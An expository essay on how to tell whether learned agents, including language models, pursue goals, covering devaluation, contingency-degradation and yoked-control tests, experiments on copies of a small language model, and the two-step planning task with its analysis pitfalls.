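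### Whose goal is it?

If engineers freeze the hallway agent's estimates after its third trial and someone then empties the box, the agent will turn right on every later trial and earn nothing. Butlin would still call each right turn an action, because the appropriate kind of learning produced it. On this view, a system gradually becomes an agent as learning explains more of what it does, and it remains one after learning stops. Kenton and colleagues would instead say that the training process was the agent.

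These answers suit different purposes. The agent's history explains why it turns right, but to predict whether it will cope with an empty box, we need to know that it can no longer adapt. On either view, the improvement during training is a property of the training process, because no single policy got better by itself.

The learning process and the policy may also suggest different goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Wright held that experiments with artificial light show that the plankton's goal is to keep the light around them constant. But natural selection probably favoured the movement for a benefit that correlates with light, such as avoiding predators. Similarly, the reward used in training can differ from the goal a policy learns.

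One could avoid choosing by attributing the goal to the process and the policy together, but it is hard to say where that larger system ends. The thermostat's creation process included its designers, and a person chose the reward for most reinforcement learners. Even the training algorithm does not have a fixed number of agents. Many algorithms combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts the reward. When Kenton and colleagues model every part, they find that the actor and critic are separate agents, with the actor trying to get high scores from the critic and the critic trying to predict accurately. A coarser model of the same system contains a single agent with an incentive to influence the reward. They consider both models accurate and conclude that what counts as a decision or an aim depends on which variables the modeller includes.

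The timescale of adaptation also matters. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective* that a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over evolutionary time. A policy with frozen weights can still adapt within its lifetime if it takes account of earlier attempts, as the language model in the maze experiment did. In that case, some of the improvement comes from the policy itself.

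Butlin's emphasis on history implies that behavioural tests cannot always distinguish agents from non-agents. Suppose someone records what a reinforcement learner does in every situation, then uses supervised learning to train a second network to behave identically. Butlin holds that the original is an agent and the copy is not, because the copy's learning was never sensitive to where its actions led. This verdict is harder to accept if developers let the original make many attempts, discard the failures and train the copy only on the successes. Success then does determine what the copy learns, though through the developers' choice of data.

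### A language model trained in two stages

Developers commonly train a language model to predict text and then train it further by reinforcement. *Machine learning, functions and goals* treats the text-prediction stage much like AlexNet's training. The feedback specifies the correct next word, and the model's guess has no effect on the text it sees next. When people later use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input. But the model cannot have learned to choose words for their later effects, because its guesses had no such effects during training. Butlin concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent.

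Dung, by contrast, says that the best way to predict what such a model will do is to attribute to it the goal of accurate text prediction. Dung and Butlin can both be right, because Dung uses "goal" in the predictive sense and Butlin uses it in a strict version of the historical sense.

Whether reinforcement then gives the model a goal can depend on what counts as one output. Suppose the model writes a reply to a prompt and receives a single score for it. If each word is an output, early words affect later inputs and share credit for the reply's score, so the training meets Butlin's condition. If the whole reply is one output, the training resembles the slot machines, because the reply has no effect on the next prompt. Butlin does not settle this case, but treats whole sentences as the outputs of a translation system. The difficulty largely disappears when training covers many steps of interaction,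 as in the maze model's training games, where an early move could earn credit for a later win.

Reinforcement explains only some of the maze model's behaviour. Its extra exploration after a failed first attempt is a good candidate for behaviour with a goal in the historical sense, because its reinforcement training rewarded success over several attempts. Its ability to write a grammatical sentence about a dead end is a much weaker candidate, because that probably comes more from training on text prediction.

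Text prediction and reinforcement could also work together. Butlin imagines a chatbot that has learned from human dialogue to predict how a user would respond to each possible reply. If it could also evaluate the resulting conversations, perhaps through reinforcement, it could choose a reply for its effects. Such a chatbot would have a goal in the outcome-representing sense, but finding out whether a real network works this way requires evidence from inside it.

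Kenton and colleagues treat each stage of training as a separate candidate for the agent. If the people scoring replies had preferred shorter ones, reinforcement learning would have produced a terser model, but the text-prediction stage would not have changed. A finished model with fixed weights cannot respond to a change in scoring that it never encounters. But MacDermott and colleagues note that people can teach language models some things in the prompt. If a user writes that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, and the model stops using it, the model itself has adapted to a change in what its actions do.

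## Does the agent act for the outcome? Devaluation and contingency tests

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it expects food, or only because past rewards have strengthened the response (the law of effect). A learning curve fits both explanations, so psychologists reduce the food's value to the rat and test whether the rat presses less before it can learn from the results of pressing.

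The test uses a definition that Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine developed in research on animal learning. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* explains that a goal-directed action combines knowledge of what the action causes with the value of that outcome. A rat that no longer wants food will keep pressing a lever for it if the rat can't register that change, or if it never learned that pressing brings the food. A habit is an action that a cue triggers because reward followed the action when the cue was present before, whatever the outcome is worth now. Dickinson and Balleine's definition is a testable version of the outcome-representing sense of "goal".

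### Making the food worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe what happened to rats that had pressed for sucrose pellets. Some ate pellets and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. For others, the pellets and the illness came at separate times. After several pairings, the first group ate fewer pellets than the second. The experimenters then returned all the rats to the lever, which no longer produced anything, and the first group pressed it less than the second.

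No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats could not learn at the lever that pressing now led to something nauseating. They seem to have pressed less because they had learned separately that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant, and they combined the two facts. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

Illness might also make a rat less active in general, and a test with two actions controls for this. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a design in which an animal learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sucrose solution, and is then given as much of one of them as it wants. An animal that was just less active would do less of both actions, whereas one that knows which action brings which outcome should cut back only on the action that brings the food it has had its fill of.

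### An example with two levers

Suppose lever A gives food worth 1 and lever B gives sugar water worth 0.6. A simple learner stores one number for each lever and updates it after each press:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the stored value of the lever, r is the reward that followed the press, and α is the learning rate, here 0.2. This is the temporal-difference rule from the previous section without its term for later rewards, since each press ends the trial. If both values start at 0, after 20 presses of each lever Q is about 0.99 for A and 0.59 for B, so the learner prefers A.

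Choosing by stored values in this way is called model-free control. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, compare it to knowing that a left turn at some junction is good without knowing which street it leads to. Under model-based control, the agent works out what each action will lead to and what that outcome is worth. To choose between A and B, a model-based agent only needs to store that A gives food and B gives sugar water, and that food is worth 1 and sugar water 0.6.

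Now the food becomes worthless, and both learners find this out away from the levers. The model-based learner changes its entry for food to 0, calculates that A is now worth nothing, and presses B on its first try. The model-free learner's 0.99 contains no information about food, so learning about food can't change it. Without feedback during the test, this learner keeps pressing A.

If the experimenter delivers the food during the test, the contrast soon disappears, because each press of A now earns 0 and reduces A's stored value by a fifth.

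| Presses of A during the test | Stored value of A | Stored value of B | Lever the learner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.59 | A |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.59 | A |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.59 | A |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.59 | B |

The model-free learner switches after only three presses. Someone who counted presses over half an hour would find both learners pressing B almost all the time, and might conclude that both had been pressing A to get the food.

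An animal still gets feedback when the food is withheld, because it can notice that its tray is empty. If the model-free learner treats an empty tray as a reward of 0, its value for A falls just as the table shows, but this would also happen if the food had kept its value. The informative comparison is therefore between animals whose food has lost its value and animals whose food has not, with neither group receiving the food during the test. If the agent is software, the experimenter can also freeze its stored values.

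In Kenton and colleagues' test, a model-free learner could pass by gradually adjusting to the change. Withholding feedback prevents this.

### Failed devaluation can look like habit

An animal may also keep working because devaluation failed and it still values the outcome. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose solution. Half the rats pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. Eight rats received an injection that made them ill straight after their one session with sucrose. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose. During the sucrose session the two groups had worked at similar rates, performing the first action 5.8 and 5.5 times a minute and the second 6.9 and 6.5 times.

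In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats that had immediately fallen ill performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. Two days later, when the experimenters let the rats earn sucrose again, the same group quickly cut back on both actions. On a simple reading, the test without sucrose had suggested that the first action was a habit.

A follow-up experiment suggested why. All the rats fell ill straight after the sucrose session. Before the test, half of them tasted sucrose again and the other half tasted only water. The rats that had tasted sucrose again performed the first action less than the others. Apparently they had to taste the sucrose to find out that they now disliked it.

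The second action poses a different problem for the test, because it declined without any new taste of sucrose. Balleine and colleagues attribute this to a Pavlovian process, in which cues close to the reward affect behaviour directly. A similar explanation could apply to an ordinary lever. If the sight of the lever reminds a rat of food that now disgusts it, the rat may press less without knowing that pressing brings the food. An experimenter can weaken this explanation by using one lever that the rat pushes left for one food and right for another, since the sight of the lever then reminds the rat of both foods equally.

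### Practice and habit

Rats with moderate training usually pass the devaluation test, but after extensive training they often keep pressing the lever for food they no longer want. Practice may thus turn a goal-directed action into a habit without hurting performance, which agrees with Tolman's worry that practice can remove evidence of purpose. A high success rate after long training is therefore poor evidence that an agent acts for the outcome.

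The effect has been hard to find in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried and failed five times to produce habits by overtraining. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a left or right foot pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the wrist on that side. One group had six training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Extra training did not make students more likely to go on pressing the pedal for that wrist. Of the other four experiments, one used an unpleasant noise, one used a computer task with rewards, and two repeated the one earlier study that had found an overtraining effect in people. In that study, by Tricomi and colleagues, participants pressed keys for snacks over one day or three, then ate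 one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it.

Two other teams have since repeated Tricomi's experiment and also found no effect of training. In both experiments, most participants kept pressing for the devalued snack even after a single day of training. The teams suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that more training adds little. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that the snack had kept some of its value. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat their winnings immediately, so they might have wanted the snack for later. They might also have thought that winning more would count as doing well, or have pressed because they were bored.

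Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore ran a version with money, in which one outcome changed from a gain to a loss. Among 107 students, the amount of training again made no difference, but most stopped responding for the devalued outcome. Those who kept responding were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the change. The researchers also reanalysed the two earlier data sets and found that habit-like pressing there, too, depended on how well the devaluation had worked. So an agent that fails a devaluation test may be pursuing a goal that the experimenter did not think of.

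Overtraining may still produce habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training on a mobile game, which participants played in daily life, reduced their sensitivity to devaluation. An exploratory analysis in the same study found that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour rather than with habit. This is a reason not to treat the psychologist's "habit" and the computer scientist's "model-free" as the same thing, and Morris and Cushman also note that researchers dispute whether they are. Some habits may instead be sequences, such as tying a shoelace, that a person selects as a whole and then carries out without evaluating each step.

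### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Dickinson and Balleine's definition also requires knowledge of what the action causes. Experimenters test this by leaving the outcome as valuable as before and making it stop depending on the action. The usual measure of dependence, which *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* uses, is

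ΔP = P(O | A) − P(O | not A),

the probability of the outcome given the action, minus its probability without the action. Suppose pressing brings food half the time and not pressing never does, so that ΔP is 0.5. The experimenter then adds free food until not pressing brings it half the time too. ΔP falls to 0, and pressing has become pointless. This is contingency degradation. Pressing still pays as often as it did, so if reward only strengthened the response before it, a rat would have no reason to slow down.

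*Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes a typical procedure. Rats first learned to press a lever five times for each reward. They then had three days of sessions with ten earned rewards and a free one in every interval between trials, so about half of all rewards were free. The experimenters measured pressing in ten unrewarded trials before those sessions and ten afterwards.

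A model-free learner can also slow down under this treatment, because it experiences the change. Suppose it stores values for both resting and pressing, and each press carries an effort penalty of 0.1. Pressing is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Resting was worth 0, but with free food its value climbs towards 0.5, and at a learning rate of 0.2 it passes 0.4 on average after eight rests. The learner then favours resting, even though it doesn't represent what causes the food to arrive. Contingency degradation is therefore weaker evidence than devaluation without feedback that an agent has a goal in the outcome-representing sense.

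The contingency test has also been no better at finding habits in people. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used a harsher version, in which responding prevents the reward, and did not detect the habits that longer training should have produced.

### Yoked controls

Another way to isolate the link between action and outcome is to give two animals the same outcomes but let only one animal's actions control them. The other animal is called yoked. If free food makes rats restless, for example, a yoked rat will show how much lever pressing comes from the food alone.

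The best-known experiment of this kind used dogs in pairs. One dog in each pair could switch off an electric shock by pushing a panel with its head. The other, "yoked" dog received the same number of shocks, each of the same length, but its panel had no effect. A day later, each dog could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Most of the yoked dogs did not learn to escape, while the dogs that could switch off the earlier shocks learned as well as dogs that had never been shocked.

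Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that two explanations fitted this result for decades. The yoked dogs might have learned that nothing they did mattered, or passivity might be the normal response to prolonged shock, which the other dogs had learned to overcome. Amat and colleagues tested this by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats ended shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to use the wheel, but in a new escape task the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control. This favours the second explanation, because if control merely spared a rat from learning that its actions were useless, silencing that region should have made no difference.

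In yoked experiments with animals, differences between the two animals in a pair also bias the results, as the psychologist Russell Church observed in 1964. Each shock ends when the animal with control presses, so the timing suits that animal's behaviour better than its partner's. Testing more pairs does not remove this bias.

### Two copies of one language model

Using copies of a trained model avoids Church's objection because the copies start out identical. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) applied the yoked design to pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The copies played a game in which they gave two answers, each either A or B. The copy with control received a reward 90% of the time after answering B and then A, and 10% of the time after any other sequence. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order whatever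 it answered. For both copies, answering B first carried a penalty of 0.2.

Across eight pairs, the copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games, compared with 634 for the yoked copies. Schulz then kept only the copies' weights and trained each copy on a new version of the game with different letters, using four target sequences in separate runs. On average, the copies with control improved on their starting scores by 4.02 points more than the yoked copies did, where a point is a hundredth of a reward. They improved more in all eight pairs. On two of the four targets, they started behind the yoked copies and still learned faster. Control had improved the copies' ability to learn as well as what they had learned, a distinction Lambert drew in Tolman's work.

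Copies with no reward training learned the new game about as fast as the yoked copies, so the advantage came mostly from having had control, and hardly at all from harm to the yoked copies. But control had also led copies to practise different answers. Schulz trained further copies to imitate the answers of the copies with control, without their individual rewards. These imitators gained 3.35 points more than copies with no reward training, close to the 3.81-point advantage of the copies with control. Practice might therefore explain most of the effect.

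A second experiment removed this difference. Schulz wrote the answers in advance, so both copies in a pair trained on the same answers in the same order. Each batch of eight games contained two rewards. One copy always received them after B-then-A, while its twin received them on games chosen without regard to the answers. Both copies then learned a new task that required three answers in a row, each chosen from three options. The probability of giving the correct sequence rose by 8.67 percentage points more for the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers, and that copy improved more in all 16 pairs.

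This is good evidence that the link between answers and rewards affected what the models learned, separately from the number of rewards and the answers they practised. It is not evidence that either copy acted for the sake of a reward. In the second experiment neither copy chose its answers, and no test changed what a reward was worth. An adaptive mechanism could produce the whole effect, because one copy's training pushed repeatedly towards a single sequence, while its twin's pushed towards whichever sequences happened to be rewarded. Schulz leaves open whether consistent pressure towards one sequence is enough to produce the effect, or whether the rewards have to follow the answers.

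The evidence also comes from simple games and two small models, and only some of each model's weights were trainable. The larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed a similar advantage of 3.90 points. A repeat with eight new starting versions of the smaller model found an overall advantage of 3.02 points, but on the target that reversed the rewarded sequence, the advantage was only 0.61 points and could have been zero.

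### Passing the test without planning

A learner can pass a devaluation test without working through the consequences of its actions step by step. The simulated agents that reproduced latent learning can do this with their store of expected visits, called a successor representation. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a compromise between model-free and model-based control. The representation stores predictions about places separately from rewards, so a change in a reward affects the agent's choices at once. But it discards the individual steps that lead from one place to another.

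Suppose an agent starts in a hall with two corridors. The left one leads to a room with food worth 1, and the right one to a room with sugar water worth 0.6. A reward that comes one step later counts for 0.9 as much, so the agent values going left at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going right at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If it learns that the food is worthless, the value of going left falls to 0, and the agent passes the devaluation test by going right on its next trial.

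Now suppose the food keeps its value, but the experimenter swaps the rooms at the ends of the corridors. The experimenter then places the agent at the far end of each corridor and lets it find out which room is there. Back in the hall, a planner would infer that the right corridor now leads to the food and go right. The successor learner has updated its predictions for the corridors but not for the hall, where it still predicts that turning left leads to food, so it goes left and arrives at the sugar water. It will correct this only after setting out from the hall again.

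Such an agent has a goal in the outcome-representing sense, because it chooses actions based on the outcome it expects and the value of that outcome. But its goal is less flexible than a planner's, and a test that changes only the outcome's value would not reveal this limitation.

### A devaluation test for trained agents

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment on a trained artificial agent, which they say has not yet been tried. It addresses a puzzle about obsessive-compulsive disorder. Gillan and colleagues found that patients kept responding for outcomes they knew had become worthless more often than healthy participants did. The patients' knowledge of which actions lead to which outcomes might be too weak to guide them, or their habits might be too strong. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to induce habits through overtraining and failed. They think this favours the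 first explanation, since overtraining should have strengthened habits.

The machine version would begin with an agent that earns rewards for responding to cues. One copy would train briefly, and an identical copy would train for much longer. The experimenters would then make one outcome worthless. They could tell the agent about the change, or they could silently cut the outcome's reward to zero in a phase of its own. They would test both copies without feedback. For an agent that kept responding, the two explanations make different predictions:

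| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | Similar insensitivity after both | Insensitivity only after long training |
| Test which outcome each response earns | Impaired knowledge | Intact knowledge |
| Silence the direct link from cue to response inside the network | Agent still responds for the worthless outcome | Agent stops responding for it |

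Schulz and Scheuber put most weight on the silencing test. Because devaluation tasks are simple, they have many possible solutions, so behaviour alone does little to identify the mechanism. A language model could also reproduce the excess-habit pattern because it has read about habits, a possibility they would check separately. But silencing is feasible only if the network has separate parts for habit and for goal-directed choice, which current networks rarely have.

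The outcome also has to be distinct from the reward. Many reinforcement learners receive only a number when they succeed, so there is no separate outcome, such as food or sugar water, for an experimenter to devalue. And if the policy's weights are frozen, its input has to include information about the devaluation. Otherwise the policy will behave as before, even if it represents the outcome in detail.

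A language model told that the food is now worthless may take the remark as an instruction to avoid the food. Obeying that instruction wouldn't show that the model had earlier responded in order to get the food. Setting the reward to zero without comment avoids this problem but requires further training, which may change the response directly. Adding a second response that earns a different outcome would help, as it does with rats, because general disruption should affect both responses.

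Researchers have simulated devaluation in models designed to reproduce it. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, for example, presents a model of the brain in which a lever activates a representation of its outcome, more strongly when the animal is hungry than when it is full. Such models can show that a proposed mechanism would produce the rats' behaviour, but they don't show whether training gives an artificial agent any such mechanism.

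The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested comes closer, because nobody designed it to fetch keys in grids without a door. It fetched them anyway, much like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. But the experimenters had not trained it to fetch keys for a reward and then made the keys worthless. It might have fetched them out of something like habit, because it wrongly expected them to be useful, or because it treated collecting them as part of the task.

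*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a task with the same ambiguity. A model estimates a block's height from repeated measurements, each of which helps less than the last, and it may stop at any time. A large number of measurements could mean that the model is deliberately pursuing accuracy, or that it is stuck repeating the same output, as language models sometimes are. A devaluation test could help distinguish the two. The experimenters could make further measurements worthless partway through, for instance by giving the model the exact height, and see whether it keeps measuring.

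## The two-step task: telling planning from stored values trial by trial

A devaluation test changes an outcome's value once, so it yields a single comparison per agent. It also needs an outcome separate from the reward, which many learned agents lack. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that avoids both problems. A first choice leads to one of two places, and the value of each place keeps changing. After every trial, the experimenters can check whether a participant has adjusted the first choice to the places' current values.

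Seventeen adults did 201 trials each. A trial began with a choice between two Tibetan characters, A and B. A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue one 30% of the time, and B did the reverse. Each screen offered two further options of its own, and the person chose one and won either a coin or nothing. The chance of winning on each of these four options drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so no one could settle on a permanent favourite. The participants knew that each character usually led to one particular screen and that this would not change, but they had to find out which one.

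### A win after a rare transition

Suppose someone chooses A, lands in the blue room by a rare transition, and wins. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that each room has one option, every value starts at 0.5, and each update moves a value halfway towards 1 after a win or halfway towards 0 after no win.

A model-free learner credits the action. A's stored value rises to 0.75 while B's stays at 0.5, so the learner prefers to repeat A.

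A planner credits the room. The blue room's value rises to 0.75, the pink room's stays at 0.5, and the planner works out what each character is worth:

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It switches to B because B usually leads to the blue room. The same calculation applies to the other cases.

| After choosing A | Stored values of A and B | Planner's values of A and B |
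|---|---|---|
| Pink room (common), win | 0.75 and 0.50: repeat | 0.675 and 0.575: repeat |
| Pink room (common), no win | 0.25 and 0.50: switch | 0.325 and 0.425: switch |
| Blue room (rare), win | 0.75 and 0.50: repeat | 0.575 and 0.675: switch |
| Blue room (rare), no win | 0.25 and 0.50: switch | 0.425 and 0.325: repeat |

The two learners disagree only after rare transitions, which is why the task includes them.

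### The statistical signature

Researchers usually measure the stay probability, which is how often a person repeats a trial's first choice on the next trial. They use it to calculate the main effect of reward, which is the stay probability after wins minus the stay probability after losses. They also calculate the interaction of reward with transition, which is the effect of winning after common transitions minus the effect after rare ones.

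Suppose a model-free learner repeats its choice 80% of the time after a win and 50% after a loss, whether the transition was common or rare. The main effect of reward is 30 percentage points, and the interaction between reward and transition is 30 − 30 = 0. Now suppose a planner repeats its choice 80% of the time after a common win or a rare loss, and 50% of the time otherwise. Its main effect of reward is 0 and its interaction is 30 − (−30) = 60 points. Researchers therefore usually treat a positive interaction as a sign of planning.

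Daw and colleagues found a reliably positive main effect in 14 of their 17 participants and a reliably positive interaction in 10. Seven participants showed both. They also fitted a model in which each first choice depends on a weighted average of a planned value and a stored value. The median weight on planning was 39%.

### Planning-like choices from model-free training

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, gave a version of the task to a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity carries over between steps and serves as a memory. Its input included its last action and the resulting reward. The researchers trained the weights with an actor-critic algorithm, which is model-free. The trials came in blocks of ten. In each block, one room, chosen at random, paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%. The transition probabilities stayed at 75%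 and 25% throughout. After training, the researchers froze the weights and analysed the network's choices.

The network produced the planner's pattern. When the researchers removed the reward from its input, it performed at chance. Because its weights were frozen, it could adjust within a block only through its internal activity, much as a language model adjusts to text in its input.

"Model-free" can thus describe either the algorithm that trains a network or the way the trained network chooses. An observer who knows that developers used a model-free algorithm can't conclude that the trained agent merely looks up stored action values. Daw and colleagues suggest that the reverse could happen in brains, with a planner's predictions training action tendencies that the person later follows without planning.

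But the result does not show that Wang's network plans, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it doesn't. A simple rule would do nearly as well. After a win in the blue room or a loss in the pink one, there is a 90% probability that the blue room is better. An agent that chose B after either event and A otherwise would win 66% of the time, compared with 70% for an agent that always knew the better room. The agent wouldn't need to calculate where B leads to follow this rule. Training could have built the rule into the weights, since the transitions were the same in every block.

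Training on more varied tasks might produce something closer to planning. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Ilin and colleagues, in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate a standard planning procedure.

### When the analysis misleads

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already simulated several agents that don't plan but behave as if they do. Their reduced version of the task has transition probabilities of 80% and 20% and one option in each room. One room pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swap between the rooms every 50 trials.

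A simple model-free learner showed a clear interaction on this task, even though its updates ignored the transition. The interaction arose from the learner's preference before the trial began. A choice counts as correct if it usually leads to the better room. The chances of each kind of trial are as follows.

| | Common, win | Rare, win | Common, no win | Rare, no win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice | 64% | 4% | 16% | 16% |
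| Incorrect choice | 16% | 16% | 64% | 4% |

A rare win is four times as likely after an incorrect choice as after a correct one. The learner makes most of its incorrect choices when its stored values are close together, or when it happens to try the action it values less. So before a rare win, it tends to have little preference for the action it chose, which makes it more likely to switch on the next trial. Common wins mostly follow correct choices, which the learner tends to make when it already has a strong preference. It is therefore more likely to repeat its choice after a common win than after a rare one, even though it learns nothing from the transition.

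Researchers can correct for this by adding a term to the analysis for whether the previous choice was correct. With this term, the interaction disappeared for the model-free learner but shrank by only about a third for the planner. When the chances of winning drifted instead of swapping, the term also had to reflect how much better the better room was. The new term correlates with the interaction, so researchers may need more data to separate them.

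In Daw's original task, transitions and rewards are so unpredictable that this distortion is tiny. Akam and colleagues do not think it undermines the human studies that used that version.

### Rules that imitate planning

The correction does not help with agents that have learned a better way of describing their situation. Akam and colleagues simulated two.

The first, called reward-as-cue, treats the last trial's room and outcome as a cue and learns by model-free reinforcement which character to choose after each of the four possible cues. It ends up with the rule described above for Wang's network. This is a habit in the psychologist's sense, triggered by a cue, yet it produces a strong interaction. Researchers can detect it by examining the effect of earlier trials. A planner's choices reflect wins and losses from several earlier trials, with gradually less weight on older ones, whereas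 the reward-as-cue agent's choices depend only on the last trial.

The second, the latent-state agent, keeps an estimate of which room is currently better. If it starts undecided, one win in the blue room raises its confidence in that room to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%, ignoring the small chance that the rooms have just swapped. It then usually chooses B, because it has a fixed rule linking "blue is better" to B. The agent represents which room is better, but not that B leads to the blue room. Its choices closely resemble a planner's even when researchers look several trials back, and it earned about as much as a planner on the reduced task.

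Akam and colleagues could still tell the two strategies apart by fitting a model of each to the simulated choices. But they had ten sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, and the differences in fit were small, particularly on the original task. A person typically does about 200 trials, and real behaviour may mix several strategies or match none of the fitted models exactly.

Model fitting also depends on which candidate models researchers include. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses two baselines for this task, a model-free learner and a mixture of model-free learning and planning, neither of which is a latent-state agent. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) lets the mixture's balance between planning and stored values vary from trial to trial, whereas Daw and colleagues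 assumed it was constant for each person.

These rules take a long time to learn, because an agent has to experience many changes in which room is better before it can discover that they work. People who do 200 trials after hearing how the task is structured are unlikely to rely on them, but heavily trained animals might. There is at least as much reason to suspect this of a network whose weights were trained on the task, so the signature is weaker evidence of planning in such a network than in Daw's volunteers.

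Akam and colleagues suggest limiting practice or looking at neural activity. They also propose changing the transitions partway through, so that A now usually leads to the blue room. A planner that keeps track of the transitions can adjust, but an agent following the rule "after a win in the blue room, choose B" will now usually end up in the wrong room. A rule based on both the better room and the current transitions could still work, but it would be considerably harder to learn.

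A successor representation would also produce the signature. Its stored predictions would match the 70% and 30% transition probabilities, so as long as those stay fixed, it would value A and B exactly as the planner does. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* proposes that part of the rat brain learns such values by temporal-difference learning, which would explain why rats with damage to that part stop responding to devaluation.

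### Planning barely pays

An agent may also be able to plan but not do so. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) simulated Daw's task with agents ranging from purely model-free to purely planning, across a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness. Relying more on planning had almost no effect on how often the agents won. Akam and colleagues similarly found that a model-free agent won 55.8% of trials and a planner 55.7%, compared with 50% for random choice.

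Kool and colleagues give five reasons:

- The options' chances of winning are usually close, differing by about 17 percentage points on average.
- They drift so slowly that a model-free learner can keep up.
- Rare transitions often take a planner to the room it was trying to avoid.
- Both kinds of agent make the second choice in the same way, and having two options in each room makes it matter less which room the agent reaches.
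- A single win or loss carries little information about an option's value.

They then designed a version in which planning earns more reward, and people relied on planning more in it than in the original.

So a weak interaction on the original task does not show that an agent can't plan, because training on that version gives it almost no incentive to. But changes that make planning worthwhile can also produce the misleading interaction. This happened on the reduced task of Akam and colleagues, where the planner won 64.9% of trials and the simple model-free agent won 59.4%.

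Another version of the task, by Doll and colleagues, removes the rare transitions. Each trial begins in one of two starting places, and both offer a sure route to either room. A planner that wins in the blue room after starting from one place will also choose the blue room from the other. A model-free learner stores separate values for each starting place, so a win from one should not affect its next choice from the other. Even here, Kool and colleagues found that a simulated model-free learner was slightly more likely to return to the room where it had just won when it began from the other starting place. If a room has been giving rewards for a while, the learner has probably come to prefer it from both places.

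A planner can even look model-free. Akam and colleagues simulated one that kept re-estimating the transitions from experience. If it gives nearly all the weight to the latest transition, then after A leads to the blue room by a rare transition and it wins there, it estimates that A leads to that room and chooses A again. Its choices resemble those of a model-free learner, even though it calculated where its action would lead, using a poor estimate of the transitions.

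### GPT-3 and CogBench

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, turned the task into a text game for GPT-3, an early large language model. The model chose a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, reached the chosen planet 70% of the time, and traded with one of two aliens for treasure or junk. In 200 games of 20 rounds each, GPT-3 was less likely to repeat its first choice after finding treasure by a rare transition, and more likely to repeat it after finding junk that way. Binz and Schulz concluded that it used a model-based approach, but warned that its behaviour might change with different prompts and that such tasks might be too easy to reveal much about intelligence.

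*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar game on 35 language models and used the size of the interaction to measure "model-basedness". GPT-4 scored well above the human average, and models with more parameters tended to score higher. In a test of five models, asking the model to reason in steps raised the measure by 65%, and asking it to first consider the general principles raised it by 119%.

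A simpler rule could explain these results. Daw's participants chose between unfamiliar characters and had to learn where each one led, whereas each option in the text game is named after its usual destination. Suppose the model reads that it took the ship to planet Y, arrived at planet X and received treasure. If it tends to write the name of the planet last associated with treasure, it will switch to X. If it received junk on planet X instead, avoiding that name would lead it to choose Y again. This is the reward-as-cue rule, except that the prompt supplies the link between each room and its action. Neither study shows that the models used this shortcut. Giving the ships arbitrary names would make it harder to use.

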